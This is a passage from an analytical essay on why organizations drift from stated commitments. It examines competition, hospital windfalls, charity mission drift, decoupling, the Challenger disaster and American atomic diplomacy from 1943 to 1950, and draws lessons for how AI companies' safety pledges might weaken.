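Competition can also improve conduct. Large cuts in import tariffs between 1992 and 2005 exposed some American manufacturing industries to more foreign competition than others. In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015), Caroline Flammer compared how companies in the two groups changed. Companies that faced new competition increased their efforts on social responsibility, which Flammer interprets as a way of standing out from foreign rivals.

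A company can score well on measures of social responsibility by announcing programmes as well as by behaving well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research that examined conduct more directly. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety, have lower injury rates, and link executives' pay to environmental and social goals. The researchers concluded that competition deters misconduct, which is nearly the opposite of what Bennett and colleagues found among garages.

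The two findings are compatible if competition makes a company more responsive to what its customers reward. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust weren't the garage's customers. Bennett and colleagues describe similar cases. Competing liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. When a third credit-rating agency entered the market, ratings rose, which benefited the companies that paid for them. By contrast, a manufacturer whose buyers care about its reputation can lose those buyers by behaving badly.

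This suggests competition will affect an AI company's promises unevenly. Business customers want their data kept private and can leave if it isn't, so competition may strengthen a promise of privacy. A promise to delay a dangerous model mostly protects people who aren't customers, while customers would like the model sooner. Competition will probably weaken that promise, unless customers come to care about it or a government makes them.

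### What hospitals did with more money and more power

Hospitals are a good test of whether organizations keep their promises once financial pressure eases. Many American hospitals are nonprofits with a stated charitable purpose, and they can be compared with for-profit hospitals that do similar work. If nonprofits neglect poor patients only because they can't afford to treat them, care for those patients should improve when the hospitals have more money.

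In 1990, California began paying large sums to hospitals that treated many patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people. In the first year, it paid more than $1.7 billion to hospitals whose combined revenue had been $3.87 billion. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) traced what happened to the money.

For every $100 that a private hospital received from 1992 to 1995, its net worth rose by about $85 if it was a nonprofit and $100 if it was for-profit. The difference is not statistically significant. Both types of hospital mostly added the money to their financial assets. Duggan found no significant increase in their spending on operations, equipment or construction.

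Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also both sought the patients who had become profitable. Public hospitals' share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from more than 42 percent before the programme to 29 percent five years later, because private hospitals attracted more of them. Public hospitals' share of uninsured patients, for whom the programme paid hospitals little extra, rose from 38 to 48 percent. Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than those running for-profit ones.

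Public hospitals couldn't make the same choice, because the local governments that owned them cut subsidies to them by roughly $100 for every $100 they received from the new source of income. This is what resource dependence would lead us to expect.

A defender of the view could reply that a windfall doesn't make a hospital financially secure. A hospital that doubts whether the state will keep paying has good reason to save, and it may spend its savings on poor patients later. Studying organizations with a lasting advantage over rivals would test the view more fairly than studying hospitals that received a few years of extra money. Duggan also notes that hospitals are unusual nonprofits, with fewer donations and volunteers than most.

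Some people argue that regulators should be more lenient when nonprofit hospitals merge, because the hospitals can use the profits from weaker competition to pay for the care of the poor. Capps, Carlton and David (2020) tested this argument in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, using detailed data from California. They found no evidence that nonprofits were more likely than for-profit hospitals to provide more charity care, or to offer unprofitable services, when their market power increased. Both types of hospital may still have become more generous, since the study only compares them with each other. But the result is evidence against the idea that nonprofits return to their charitable mission when competition weakens.

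Duggan's follow-up paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, partly supports the view. It showed that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded more strongly to the payments for Medicaid patients than other nonprofits did. Duggan attributes this to competition rather than a shortage of money. So rivals can make a nonprofit behave more like a business, though greater market power doesn't seem to make it more charitable.

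These results are consistent if we distinguish being able to keep a promise from choosing to keep it. A hospital with no money to spare can't treat many people for free, whatever its managers want. When it has money, someone still has to choose to spend it on poor patients rather than add it to reserves, even if the hospital has no rivals. Similarly, an AI company with a secure one-year lead could easily spend six weeks on outside testing, but its leaders could also use that time to extend the lead. They may never feel secure enough to stop, even if everyone outside thinks they have won. Dominant companies such as the Bell System and Facebook had this freedom for years, so their records matter more here than the behaviour of firms fighting to survive.

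Regaining a lead may not reverse the effects of losing it. When rivals catch up, an organization may drop promises it can no longer afford, and it may keep the looser, less expensive rules even after those rivals fall behind again.

### Whether the source of a charity's money predicts mission drift

Resource dependence theory also suggests that charities will drift from their missions when they rely on people who want something else from them. Bullock (2022) tested this in *Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory*, using 8,359 tax returns from 961 publicly supported American charities, covering 2010 to 2021. Bullock expected more drift among charities that earned commercial income or received government funding, but found no evidence of it for either source. Neither the management practices that the theory recommends for coping with dependence nor stigma attached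 to the organization had a significant effect on drift.

This is a sizeable study, with an average of nearly nine returns per charity, and it counts against the common assumption that commercial income corrupts charities. But tax returns are a crude record of what a charity does, containing its finances and short descriptions of its mission and programmes. They could easily fail to show a change like the TVA's, in which the words stayed the same but different people benefited.

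Emerson's definition of power depends less on the type of funding than on whether an organization could get the same thing elsewhere. A charity with thirty government grants can risk offending one of the agencies, while a charity with one large private donor may not be able to refuse that donor anything. In *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, Cornforth (2014) identifies heavy dependence on a single provider as a cause of drift, though this is a theoretical argument and not a test. To judge whether money is likely to change an AI company's promises, it would be more useful to know how much of that money comes from its largest investor, and whether anyone else could replace it, than to know whether the company is a nonprofit or a business.

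## The view that stated values follow audiences and internal politics

On the third view, stated values are messages to the people who read them. An organization changes them when it needs to please new readers, or when a different group inside it gains control of the writing. The charities in Bullock's study described their missions on tax returns, which officials read and donors can look up. An AI company's safety policy is read by regulators, customers, journalists and potential employees, who don't all want the same things from it. If this view is right, a laboratory will rewrite its pledge if its readers or leaders change and keep it if they don't, whether or not it has made a great discovery.

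Pfeffer and Salancik also thought that organizations respond to outsiders, but they expected the response to include changes in conduct as well as words. The TVA, for example, bought less land. People who hold the third view think an organization can often satisfy outsiders by changing what it tells them, while its staff go on working much as before.

### Promises for display

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so many formal policies that barely affect daily work. They argued that people share ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department and a safety programme. An organization that adopts these things gains support whether or not they achieve anything. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different sources conflict. Managers would harm the work by enforcing them all, but would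 lose outsiders' trust by rejecting them. Meyer and Rowan used the term "decoupling" for the way managers publicly keep the formal commitments while letting staff work out informally how to do their jobs.

Decoupling works only as long as nobody looks too closely. Meyer and Rowan argued that decoupled organizations keep their goals vague and avoid measuring results. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat but not how many they cure. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and accrediting agencies tend to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because a serious inspection would imply that somebody was acting in bad faith.

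Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling, meaning a gap between stated policy and actual practice, where customers can easily judge the product, as a builder can by measuring a steel beam. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can judge whether its tests for dangerous capabilities are any good, so by their reasoning decoupling is likely in its safety policies.

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, the Swedish researcher Nils Brunsson (1986) distinguished what organizations say, what they decide and what they produce, and argued that each can satisfy a different group. One Swedish city had money for only one large building project. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked a new school first among 44 projects and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last. The budget included four other projects, and the city built one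 of them, a new town hall. Within a year, supporters of many different projects had each received something, though most got only a place on a list.

Stated values can vary with the audience without anyone lying. In one city, some politicians agreed to decisions in the city government, which normally met in private, and then voted against them in the public council, where they thought their job was to show disagreement. Brunsson later developed the argument in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989).

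The part of this view most relevant to exclusive access is Brunsson's suggestion that strong words in one direction can make it easier to act in the other. If so, a company would have most reason to publish a strong statement about caution just when it was about to do something risky, and outsiders who found the statement reassuring would be misreading a sign of risk. Brunsson's evidence comes from a handful of Swedish local governments, whose voters really did want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it.

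### Deviations that nobody adds up

An organization can also depart from its rules without anyone intending or benefiting from it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after one of its booster rockets failed. A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken the rules for reporting safety concerns. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan reviewed the records, including more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, and found that the managers had followed the rules.

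According to Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the engineers had not expected the boosters to suffer damage in flight. When some appeared, they investigated, found a local cause, fixed it and declared the risk acceptable. They then judged the next case of damage against what they had already accepted. Over several years they came to tolerate far more damage than they had at first, although each decision looked reasonable when they made it.

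NASA had reviewers to catch such mistakes, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the engineers' own analysis of each one. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing what happens elsewhere in it. After the disaster, two investigators who weren't engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches, which nobody at NASA had done, and the connection was obvious. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

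Vaughan attributes this to financial pressure as well as poor communication. NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, and concern about cost and schedule discouraged engineers from stopping flights for more tests. So structural secrecy can work together with the need for money.

An AI company that has promised outside testing of every significantly new model could break that promise in the same way. Its engineers might compare each update with the previous one and correctly find the difference small. After ten updates, the company could be running a very different model that no outsider has tested, even though nobody decided to skip a test.

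### Which changes get announced

Decoupling and structural secrecy can leave the same gap between words and conduct, but they should produce different announcements. A company that decouples will announce new commitments to win approval and say little about whether anyone carries them out. If it loosens a commitment, it has a reason to keep quiet. Grimes and colleagues expect organizations accused of drift to try first to hide the change or play it down. These organizations may also defend the change as consistent with the old mission, or broaden the mission to cover the new activity, as Tesla did when it moved into energy storage and dropped "Motors" from its name.

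Under structural secrecy, nobody announces the drift because nobody knows it has happened. Even if the company published a complete and honest log of its decisions, the drift would not appear in it, because no single decision caused it.

The silent revisions Zhu found in AI companies' frameworks are hard to interpret because either decoupling or structural secrecy could explain them. A company may leave a weakened clause out of its summary of changes because it hopes nobody will notice, or because several people each edited a paragraph and whoever wrote the summary never compared the two versions. Internal records could settle the matter, since decoupling should leave some trace of people discussing how to present the change, while structural secrecy should leave a long series of small, sensible approvals.

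### Coalitions inside nonprofits

The third view attributes changes in stated values to outside audiences and internal politics, and the evidence for these two explanations differs. *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan, 2013) examined both in 152 internationally active nonprofits over 14 years and found 266 changes in the language of their missions and 131 changes in substance. On average, more than a tenth of the organizations reworded their missions each year, so rewording is fairly ordinary and doesn't need a dramatic cause.

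Neither a nonprofit's field of work nor the composition of its board helped predict changes to its mission, as both should have if nonprofits adjusted their missions to fit what outsiders considered proper. Only two characteristics were significantly related to mission change. Nonprofits that had formal members and those that provided services changed their missions less. The results for money were inconsistent, and where government funding mattered at all, it was associated with fewer changes of any kind.

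Berlan then studied four nonprofits in detail and found that people within each one disagreed about what its mission meant. Change usually came when a small group with a shared interpretation won control of decisions. At Water For People, which works on water and sanitation in poor countries, a new director of international programmes formed an alliance with headquarters staff and some country managers. They persuaded the management and board to give up scattered one-off projects and commit to particular communities for the long term. The mission statement stayed the same throughout, but the organization's interpretation of it changed, starting well below the top.

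The groups behind the biggest changes started with three to ten people, typically a few leaders or board members and a larger number of middle-ranking staff. They often bypassed their opponents instead of convincing them, and over time some of the opponents left. The nonprofits mostly chose a direction first and then looked for donors to fund it, and three major donors whom Berlan interviewed gave the same account.

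The evidence for coalitions comes entirely from these four cases, because the larger dataset contained nothing about internal politics. All four organizations were also well established and financially fairly stable. Berlan acknowledges that the interviews may understate outside pressure, because people like to think they made their own decisions.

*The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (2015) provides better evidence that outsiders have influence. It found that the services and beneficiaries named in the mission statements of a nonprofit's partners predicted later changes in the nonprofit's own statement. Copying is a plausible explanation, but partners also often face the same problems. If refugees arrive in a city, several charities may add them to their missions at different times. Berlan's interviewees hardly mentioned copying, though people who pick up a phrase from a partner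 may not remember where they got it. A company with exclusive access would not be protected from this influence, since it would still read what other companies publish.

### When an organization should change its mission

Grimes and colleagues point out that audiences judge an organization by whether it is true to what they believe it to be and by whether it responds to the world around it. Doing well on the first can mean doing badly on the second, though critics of mission drift tend to assume that the original mission deserved to last. The video-rental chain Blockbuster kept to its shops and tried to buy its main rival in that business while Netflix was mailing DVDs to people's homes.

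Grimes and colleagues also predict that organizations with very little control over their money will change their core work to suit whoever funds them. Organizations with a great deal to spare will change it too, because nobody has to stop a pet project. Those in the middle will mostly stick to their core work. If this is right, the first two views each describe one end of the scale. Nobody has tested the prediction in this form, and it concerns business models rather than promises. Grimes and colleagues also concede that drift that helps an organization may not help society.

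The American polio charity is a more sympathetic case than any company. President Franklin Roosevelt and his law partner Basil O'Connor set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 (Mawdsley, 2016, *Salk Hops*). Small public donations paid for the research that produced a successful vaccine in the mid-1950s. The foundation had by then largely achieved its purpose, but it still had a national fundraising campaign and thousands of devoted volunteers. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* says these volunteers faced the question of what to do with their energy once the job was done. The sociologist David Sills, who studied them in a 1957 book, thought the foundation was well placed to take up another goal, partly because many volunteers valued it for more than the fight against polio.

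The foundation turned to birth defects and arthritis in 1958. O'Connor said the plans had been "many years in the making", according to Time's *Medicine*. The foundation had delivered what it promised before it moved on, and it announced the new programme publicly, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. That is very different from quietly dropping a promise that people still rely on.

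The change is still open to criticism. Mawdsley notes that vaccination was difficult and that teenagers were especially hard to reach, so the foundation could have spent more years on polio and then closed. Its staff had an obvious interest in keeping it open. But the case also counts against the strongest form of the third view, because the foundation's technical success mattered. Without the vaccine, it would have had no reason to look for a new cause.

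### Organizations that pay for their values

Some organizations keep their stated values even when doing so loses them money, which we wouldn't expect if those values were only messages. ActionAid, one of Berlan's four cases, got about 70 percent of its income from people who sponsored individual children. It decided to move from running aid projects to helping poor people claim their rights, which risked losing those sponsors, and it had to persuade them to stay. The sponsors' share of its income fell to about half, partly because it deliberately looked for money elsewhere. ActionAid also resisted a major funder that wanted to change how it reported on its work. Water For People lost some donors with each big change of direction.

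A defender of the third view can reply that these organizations were giving up one audience to please another. That is sometimes true, but the reply is useful only if the defender names the audience in advance, because any behaviour can be explained by choosing the audience afterwards.

Internal politics is a better answer. The people who won the argument at ActionAid believed in what they were doing and accepted the risk. But this is a large concession, because it means stated values can reflect real convictions, at least those of whoever is in charge.

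Stated values can also become binding after an organization adopts them for show. *Talk Action Dynamics* observes that people widely expect organizations to do what they say, and that a mismatch often causes controversy. The pressure can also come from inside. If a company hires safety researchers mainly to make its policy look credible, those researchers might want the policy kept and complain if it isn't.

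The third view therefore explains wording better than conduct, and most of its predictions on the four tests are about wording. If it is right, the wording should change after a new investor, regulator or chief executive arrives, whether or not the organization has just made a discovery. This is hard to check when a powerful technology attracts new audiences, such as the military. It is easier to test when the advantage is secret, because outsiders who don't know about it can't ask for different promises. If an organization rewrites its public commitments after a secret breakthrough, while its leaders and readers stay the same, the third view is probably wrong about that organization.

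If this view is right, changes in stated values should depend on the number and power of new readers, not on the size of the lead. When rivals catch up, the new wording should remain until the audience that wanted it loses interest or the group that wrote it loses control. Organizations with similar readers should revise their promises at about the same time, whether they are ahead or behind.

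## The United States and the atomic bomb, 1943–1950

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Few organizations have come closer to exclusive access to a powerful technology. The monopoly also had a clear beginning and end, so we can compare what American leaders promised before, during and after it. If having an advantage weakens commitments, American promises should have weakened after 1945 and recovered somewhat after 1949, but they should have weakened most after 1949 if the cause is competition from rivals.

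The comparison isn't clean, because the Cold War began in the same four years and would have strained American promises even without a bomb.

### A bomb to forestall Germany

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was one of them. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

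Hardly anyone followed Rotblat in leaving the project. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

This account of Rotblat's departure may be a little too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British pushed him out. Groves was worried about foreign scientists carrying secrets home, and Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, so removing him made the job of the head of the British team easier. Rotblat also stayed for about eight months after hearing Groves's remark and did not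 publish his account until 1985.

Whatever Rotblat's reasons were, the project went on. Nobody had publicly promised to stop if Germany dropped out, because the project was secret. In September 1944, with Germany still fighting, President Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, met at Hyde Park, New York, and signed a short note on the bomb. According to the copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, they thought they might use the bomb against Japan, and they rejected a proposal to tell the world about it and seek an international agreement.

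The project did not slow down after the rival disappeared, which counts against a simple version of the view that rivals drive organizations to do dangerous things. But the United States was still at war with Japan, so it had another reason to continue. The project's purpose changed before anyone had a working bomb, so having one can't have caused the change, although expecting to have one might have.

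### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

British scientists had been among the first to study whether a bomb was possible, and Churchill wanted full access to the American work. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, he hoped that a joint monopoly would win the war and then secure the peace.

He got much of what he wanted in August 1943. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. They would share research fully, but would share information about the design and operation of large plants only if it helped to finish the bomb as early as possible. Britain also let the president decide what share of any postwar industrial benefits would be fair.

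In the Hyde Park note, Roosevelt and Churchill went further and agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, American officials had no authenticated copy, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

These promises were specific enough to count as commitments, except that no outsider could check them. Most members of Congress did not know they existed. The United States kept one of them at the most important moment, when it obtained British consent in July 1945 before using the atomic bomb on Japan.

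### An offer to give up the bomb

Time reported that President Truman, in a speech in October 1945, called the bomb a "sacred trust" and hoped that the world would one day outlaw atomic weapons. Three weeks later he made a more definite promise with Prime Ministers Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada. In a declaration that Truman read to reporters (Truman Library, 1945), the three leaders said that no nation could in fact have a monopoly on such weapons. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same. They would withhold industrial methods, which were largely the same as those for making bombs, until there were enforceable safeguards. They asked the new United Nations to set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons.

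They did not say when this should happen or what would count as an effective safeguard, but they said the commission should work in stages and complete each one before starting the next.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how American officials came to support such a plan. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a harder line at first, but he accepted the idea of international control after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. The offer therefore came partly from disappointment with the monopoly, as well as from fear of an arms race.

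In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced the detailed version of the plan for international control. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied most of the ideas. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could reliably find a secret bomb factory inside a legitimate national industry. They therefore proposed that a new international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium, refine them, and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. This would make inspection much easier, because any country found running such a plant itself would plainly be breaking the rules.

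The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. Countries could still run safer reactors for power and research, using material treated in a way that experts then mistakenly believed would make it useless for bombs. The consultants also expected the Authority to do its own research on explosives, since an agency that only enforced rules would fall behind the people it was monitoring.

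The plan would have ended the American monopoly gradually, with the United States handing over its knowledge, plants and bombs in phases. The country could have kept making bombs until the Authority existed. "Today the United States has a monopoly in atomic weapons," the consultants wrote in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Every other country would have had to trust the Americans throughout the transition.

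### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch did not want simply to deliver someone else's proposal, and he altered it before he spoke on 14 June 1946.

The November declaration and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan already included stages, although some accounts present the staged surrender of weapons as Baruch's idea. His main addition was punishment. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country should be able to block it with a veto in the UN Security Council. Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, which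 considers its addition Baruch's only major change. Zaidi and Dafoe find other changes. Baruch wanted private companies to keep much of the mining and refining, and he put a survey of uranium deposits at the start of the process.

Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over the know-how only after a system of control was in effective operation. Before then, the Soviets would have had to reveal their uranium resources and would have learned little in return. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much.

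Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, the Soviets also argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

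In October 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, publicly called Baruch's plan a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly. Papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he and Stalin then became somewhat more flexible in public. In November, after the Americans complained that the Soviet position contained no controls, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. On the last day of 1946, the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council ensured that the proposals would not be adopted.

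Any country without the bomb could reasonably have raised the Soviet objection to the order of the steps, but it probably wasn't the real obstacle. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme. The failure of the talks therefore doesn't show that the American offer was insincere.

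### Generosity, self-interest and domestic politics

On the most favourable reading, the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb when it was the only country that had one and nobody could force it to. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes an American guarantee to eliminate the entire stockpile once no other state could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan believed it could work.

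A more sceptical reading is that the Americans chose terms that would prolong the monopoly. Baruch and his associates thought they were offering as much as the country safely could, and were content to have no deal, which they expected would leave the United States dominant for decades. Baruch's refusal to give way on the veto is perhaps the best evidence for this reading. The only real sanction for serious cheating would have been the threat of war, which a veto could not prevent, so Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically. Some American officials disagreed with Baruch about it, and a negotiator who badly wanted an agreement could have conceded the point without losing much.

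Stages are weaker evidence, since a perfectly sincere government would also want to see inspections working before it destroyed its bombs.

How long people expected the monopoly to last seems to have affected how much they were willing to offer. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had warned in 1944, correctly, that other countries could catch up within about four years, and they favoured sharing scientific information. Groves usually said twenty years. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he could not explain to most of the people he was advising. Truman believed him. Trading a monopoly for a treaty is much more attractive if you expect to lose the monopoly in four years than if you expect to keep it for twenty.

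Domestic politics explains some things that the monopoly doesn't. The American advantage hardly changed between March and June 1946, yet the American terms became tougher. The negotiator and the political mood had changed. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February and turned the public against sharing. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the Army had also discharged nearly seven million people by April, which made the bomb seem more important to the country's defence. Some officials supported negotiations mainly because voters liked them, and Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department.

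These readings apply to different people. The consultants made a sincere offer with cautious terms, and Baruch added conditions that made agreement less likely. Truman was interested at first, but by the middle of 1946 the administration had largely given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mostly for propaganda. Its public commitment to international control did not change, while its weapons programme continued separately. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

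### Cutting off Britain

The promises to Britain are a better test than the offer to the Soviet Union, because Britain was a friendly country and their wording was fairly precise. On 16 November 1945, the day after their public declaration, Truman, Attlee and King signed a short private memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months, the British and Americans were arguing about what that phrase meant.

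Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help with the design. Attlee argued that full cooperation had to mean at least a full exchange of information, particularly since Britain had given up its own wartime work to help the American project. In his reply of April 1946, which he quotes in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman said that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help Britain build a plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had. He also did not want people to say that he had announced a plan for international control one day and made a secret deal to spread the technology the next. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman thought the disputed phrase covered only basic science.

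This is a very clear case of reinterpretation, with both sides on record about the meaning of the same four words. The Canadians could have settled the matter but preferred not to. Attlee asked King to take a strong position, and King sent a letter saying only that Canada had always given the Americans full information. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) described this letter as a way to avoid interpreting the agreement at all.

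Truman's reading is very hard to reconcile with the Hyde Park note, in which Roosevelt had promised full collaboration after the war for military as well as commercial purposes. It did have some support in the Quebec Agreement, which limited the exchange of information about large plants and was meant to finish the bomb during the war. American officials also worried that a plutonium plant in Britain would be exposed in a future war, and that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations during the negotiations there.

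Congress then wrote a disputed reading into law. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put atomic energy under a civilian commission and forbade exchanging information on its industrial uses with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In a letter to the Senate committee that February, Truman (1946) had asked that the commission be able to carry out any future international agreements at once, and the Act gave such agreements precedence over its own rules. But Wu suggests that the Act's strict secrecy may have made other countries doubt American promises to give up the monopoly.

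The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was largely consistent with the public declaration of November 1945, in which the American, British and Canadian leaders had said they would withhold industrial information until safeguards existed. But it broke the private promises to Britain. Most of the legislators who voted for it did not know this, because the executive branch had kept the wartime agreements secret from them. Leading senators learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, and were appalled that Britain had a say over American use of the bomb.

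The United States returned to negotiations with Britain when it needed uranium. The two countries had divided new ore equally since July 1946, and by late 1947 Britain had far more than it could use while the American programme was running short. Most of the aims Arneson lists for the negotiations concerned uranium. Under the resulting arrangement of January 1948, the United States got most of the available ore. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas but lost its right of consent, because the arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement.

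Attlee had complained in 1946 that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on sharing information, which benefited Britain. Roitto (2015), a doctoral thesis on British atomic policy, similarly concludes that the Americans seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against the British to strengthen their own position. All of this fits resource dependence well. The United States had little reason to keep its promises once it no longer needed British scientists, but it became more accommodating when it needed British ore, even though it still had a monopoly on the bomb.

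### The size of the stockpile

The monopoly was much weaker in practice than it looked from outside. These are figures that the U.S. government has since declassified.

| Year | American warheads | Main event for the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Declaration in favour of international control |
| 1946 | 9 | Baruch Plan and Atomic Energy Act |
| 1947 | 13 | UN talks continue with little hope of agreement |
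| 1948 | 50 | New arrangement with Britain replaces the Quebec Agreement |
| 1949 | 170 | Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | Decision to develop the hydrogen bomb |

The dispute with Britain and the hardening of the terms for international control both came in 1946, when the United States had nine bombs. If a bigger advantage made leaders more willing to break promises, we would expect the worst breaches in 1948 and 1949, when the country had the most bombs and still had no rival. But hardly anyone knew how many bombs there were, so American leaders may have responded to the idea of a monopoly more than to its military value.

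The small stockpile also helps to explain why the United States did not use its monopoly to prevent anyone else from getting the bomb. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. Truman never adopted such a policy, which counts against the claim that a government will do anything it can do without being punished. But principle is unlikely to be the only reason, since a few dozen bombs might not have defeated the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have invaded western Europe in response.

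The most public calls for preventive war came after the American monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants if someone gave him the order. The administration disowned Matthews, and Truman told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war. NSC 68, a secret policy paper written that spring, had also rejected the idea. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that such thinking was nevertheless widespread in the government in those years, as officials watched the American lead shrink.

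### After the Soviet test

In September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Many American officials had expected this to take several more years, and they now argued about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In October, a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to build it. Most of them thought the United States could set an example by holding back, and that its existing bombs were enough to deter a Soviet attack even if the Soviets built the new weapon first. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes their objections as both moral and practical.

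Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviets would build one whatever the Americans did. On 31 January 1950, Truman met for about seven minutes with his three senior advisers on the question. He asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and they said yes. He announced the same day that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

This is what the second view would predict, since a rival appeared and Truman rejected the arguments for restraint within five months. The United States didn't break a promise, because it had never undertaken not to build a larger bomb. Truman repeated the old commitment in his announcement, saying that the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, though the UN talks had stopped two months earlier. In 1946 that commitment might have led the United States to give up its monopoly,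 but by 1950 Truman could repeat it without having to give anything up, because nobody was negotiating. Mahoney and Thelen would call this drift, since the words stayed the same while events removed most of their effect.

The specific promises, mostly promises to share, weakened during the monopoly, mainly in its first year. The arsenal grew fastest after the monopoly ended, from 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 10,000 ten years later by Zaidi and Dafoe's count. A monopoly may therefore put promises to share at risk, because a country that alone has a technology gains little by sharing it. Losing the monopoly to a rival may put promises of restraint at risk, because the country then finds it hard to hold back.

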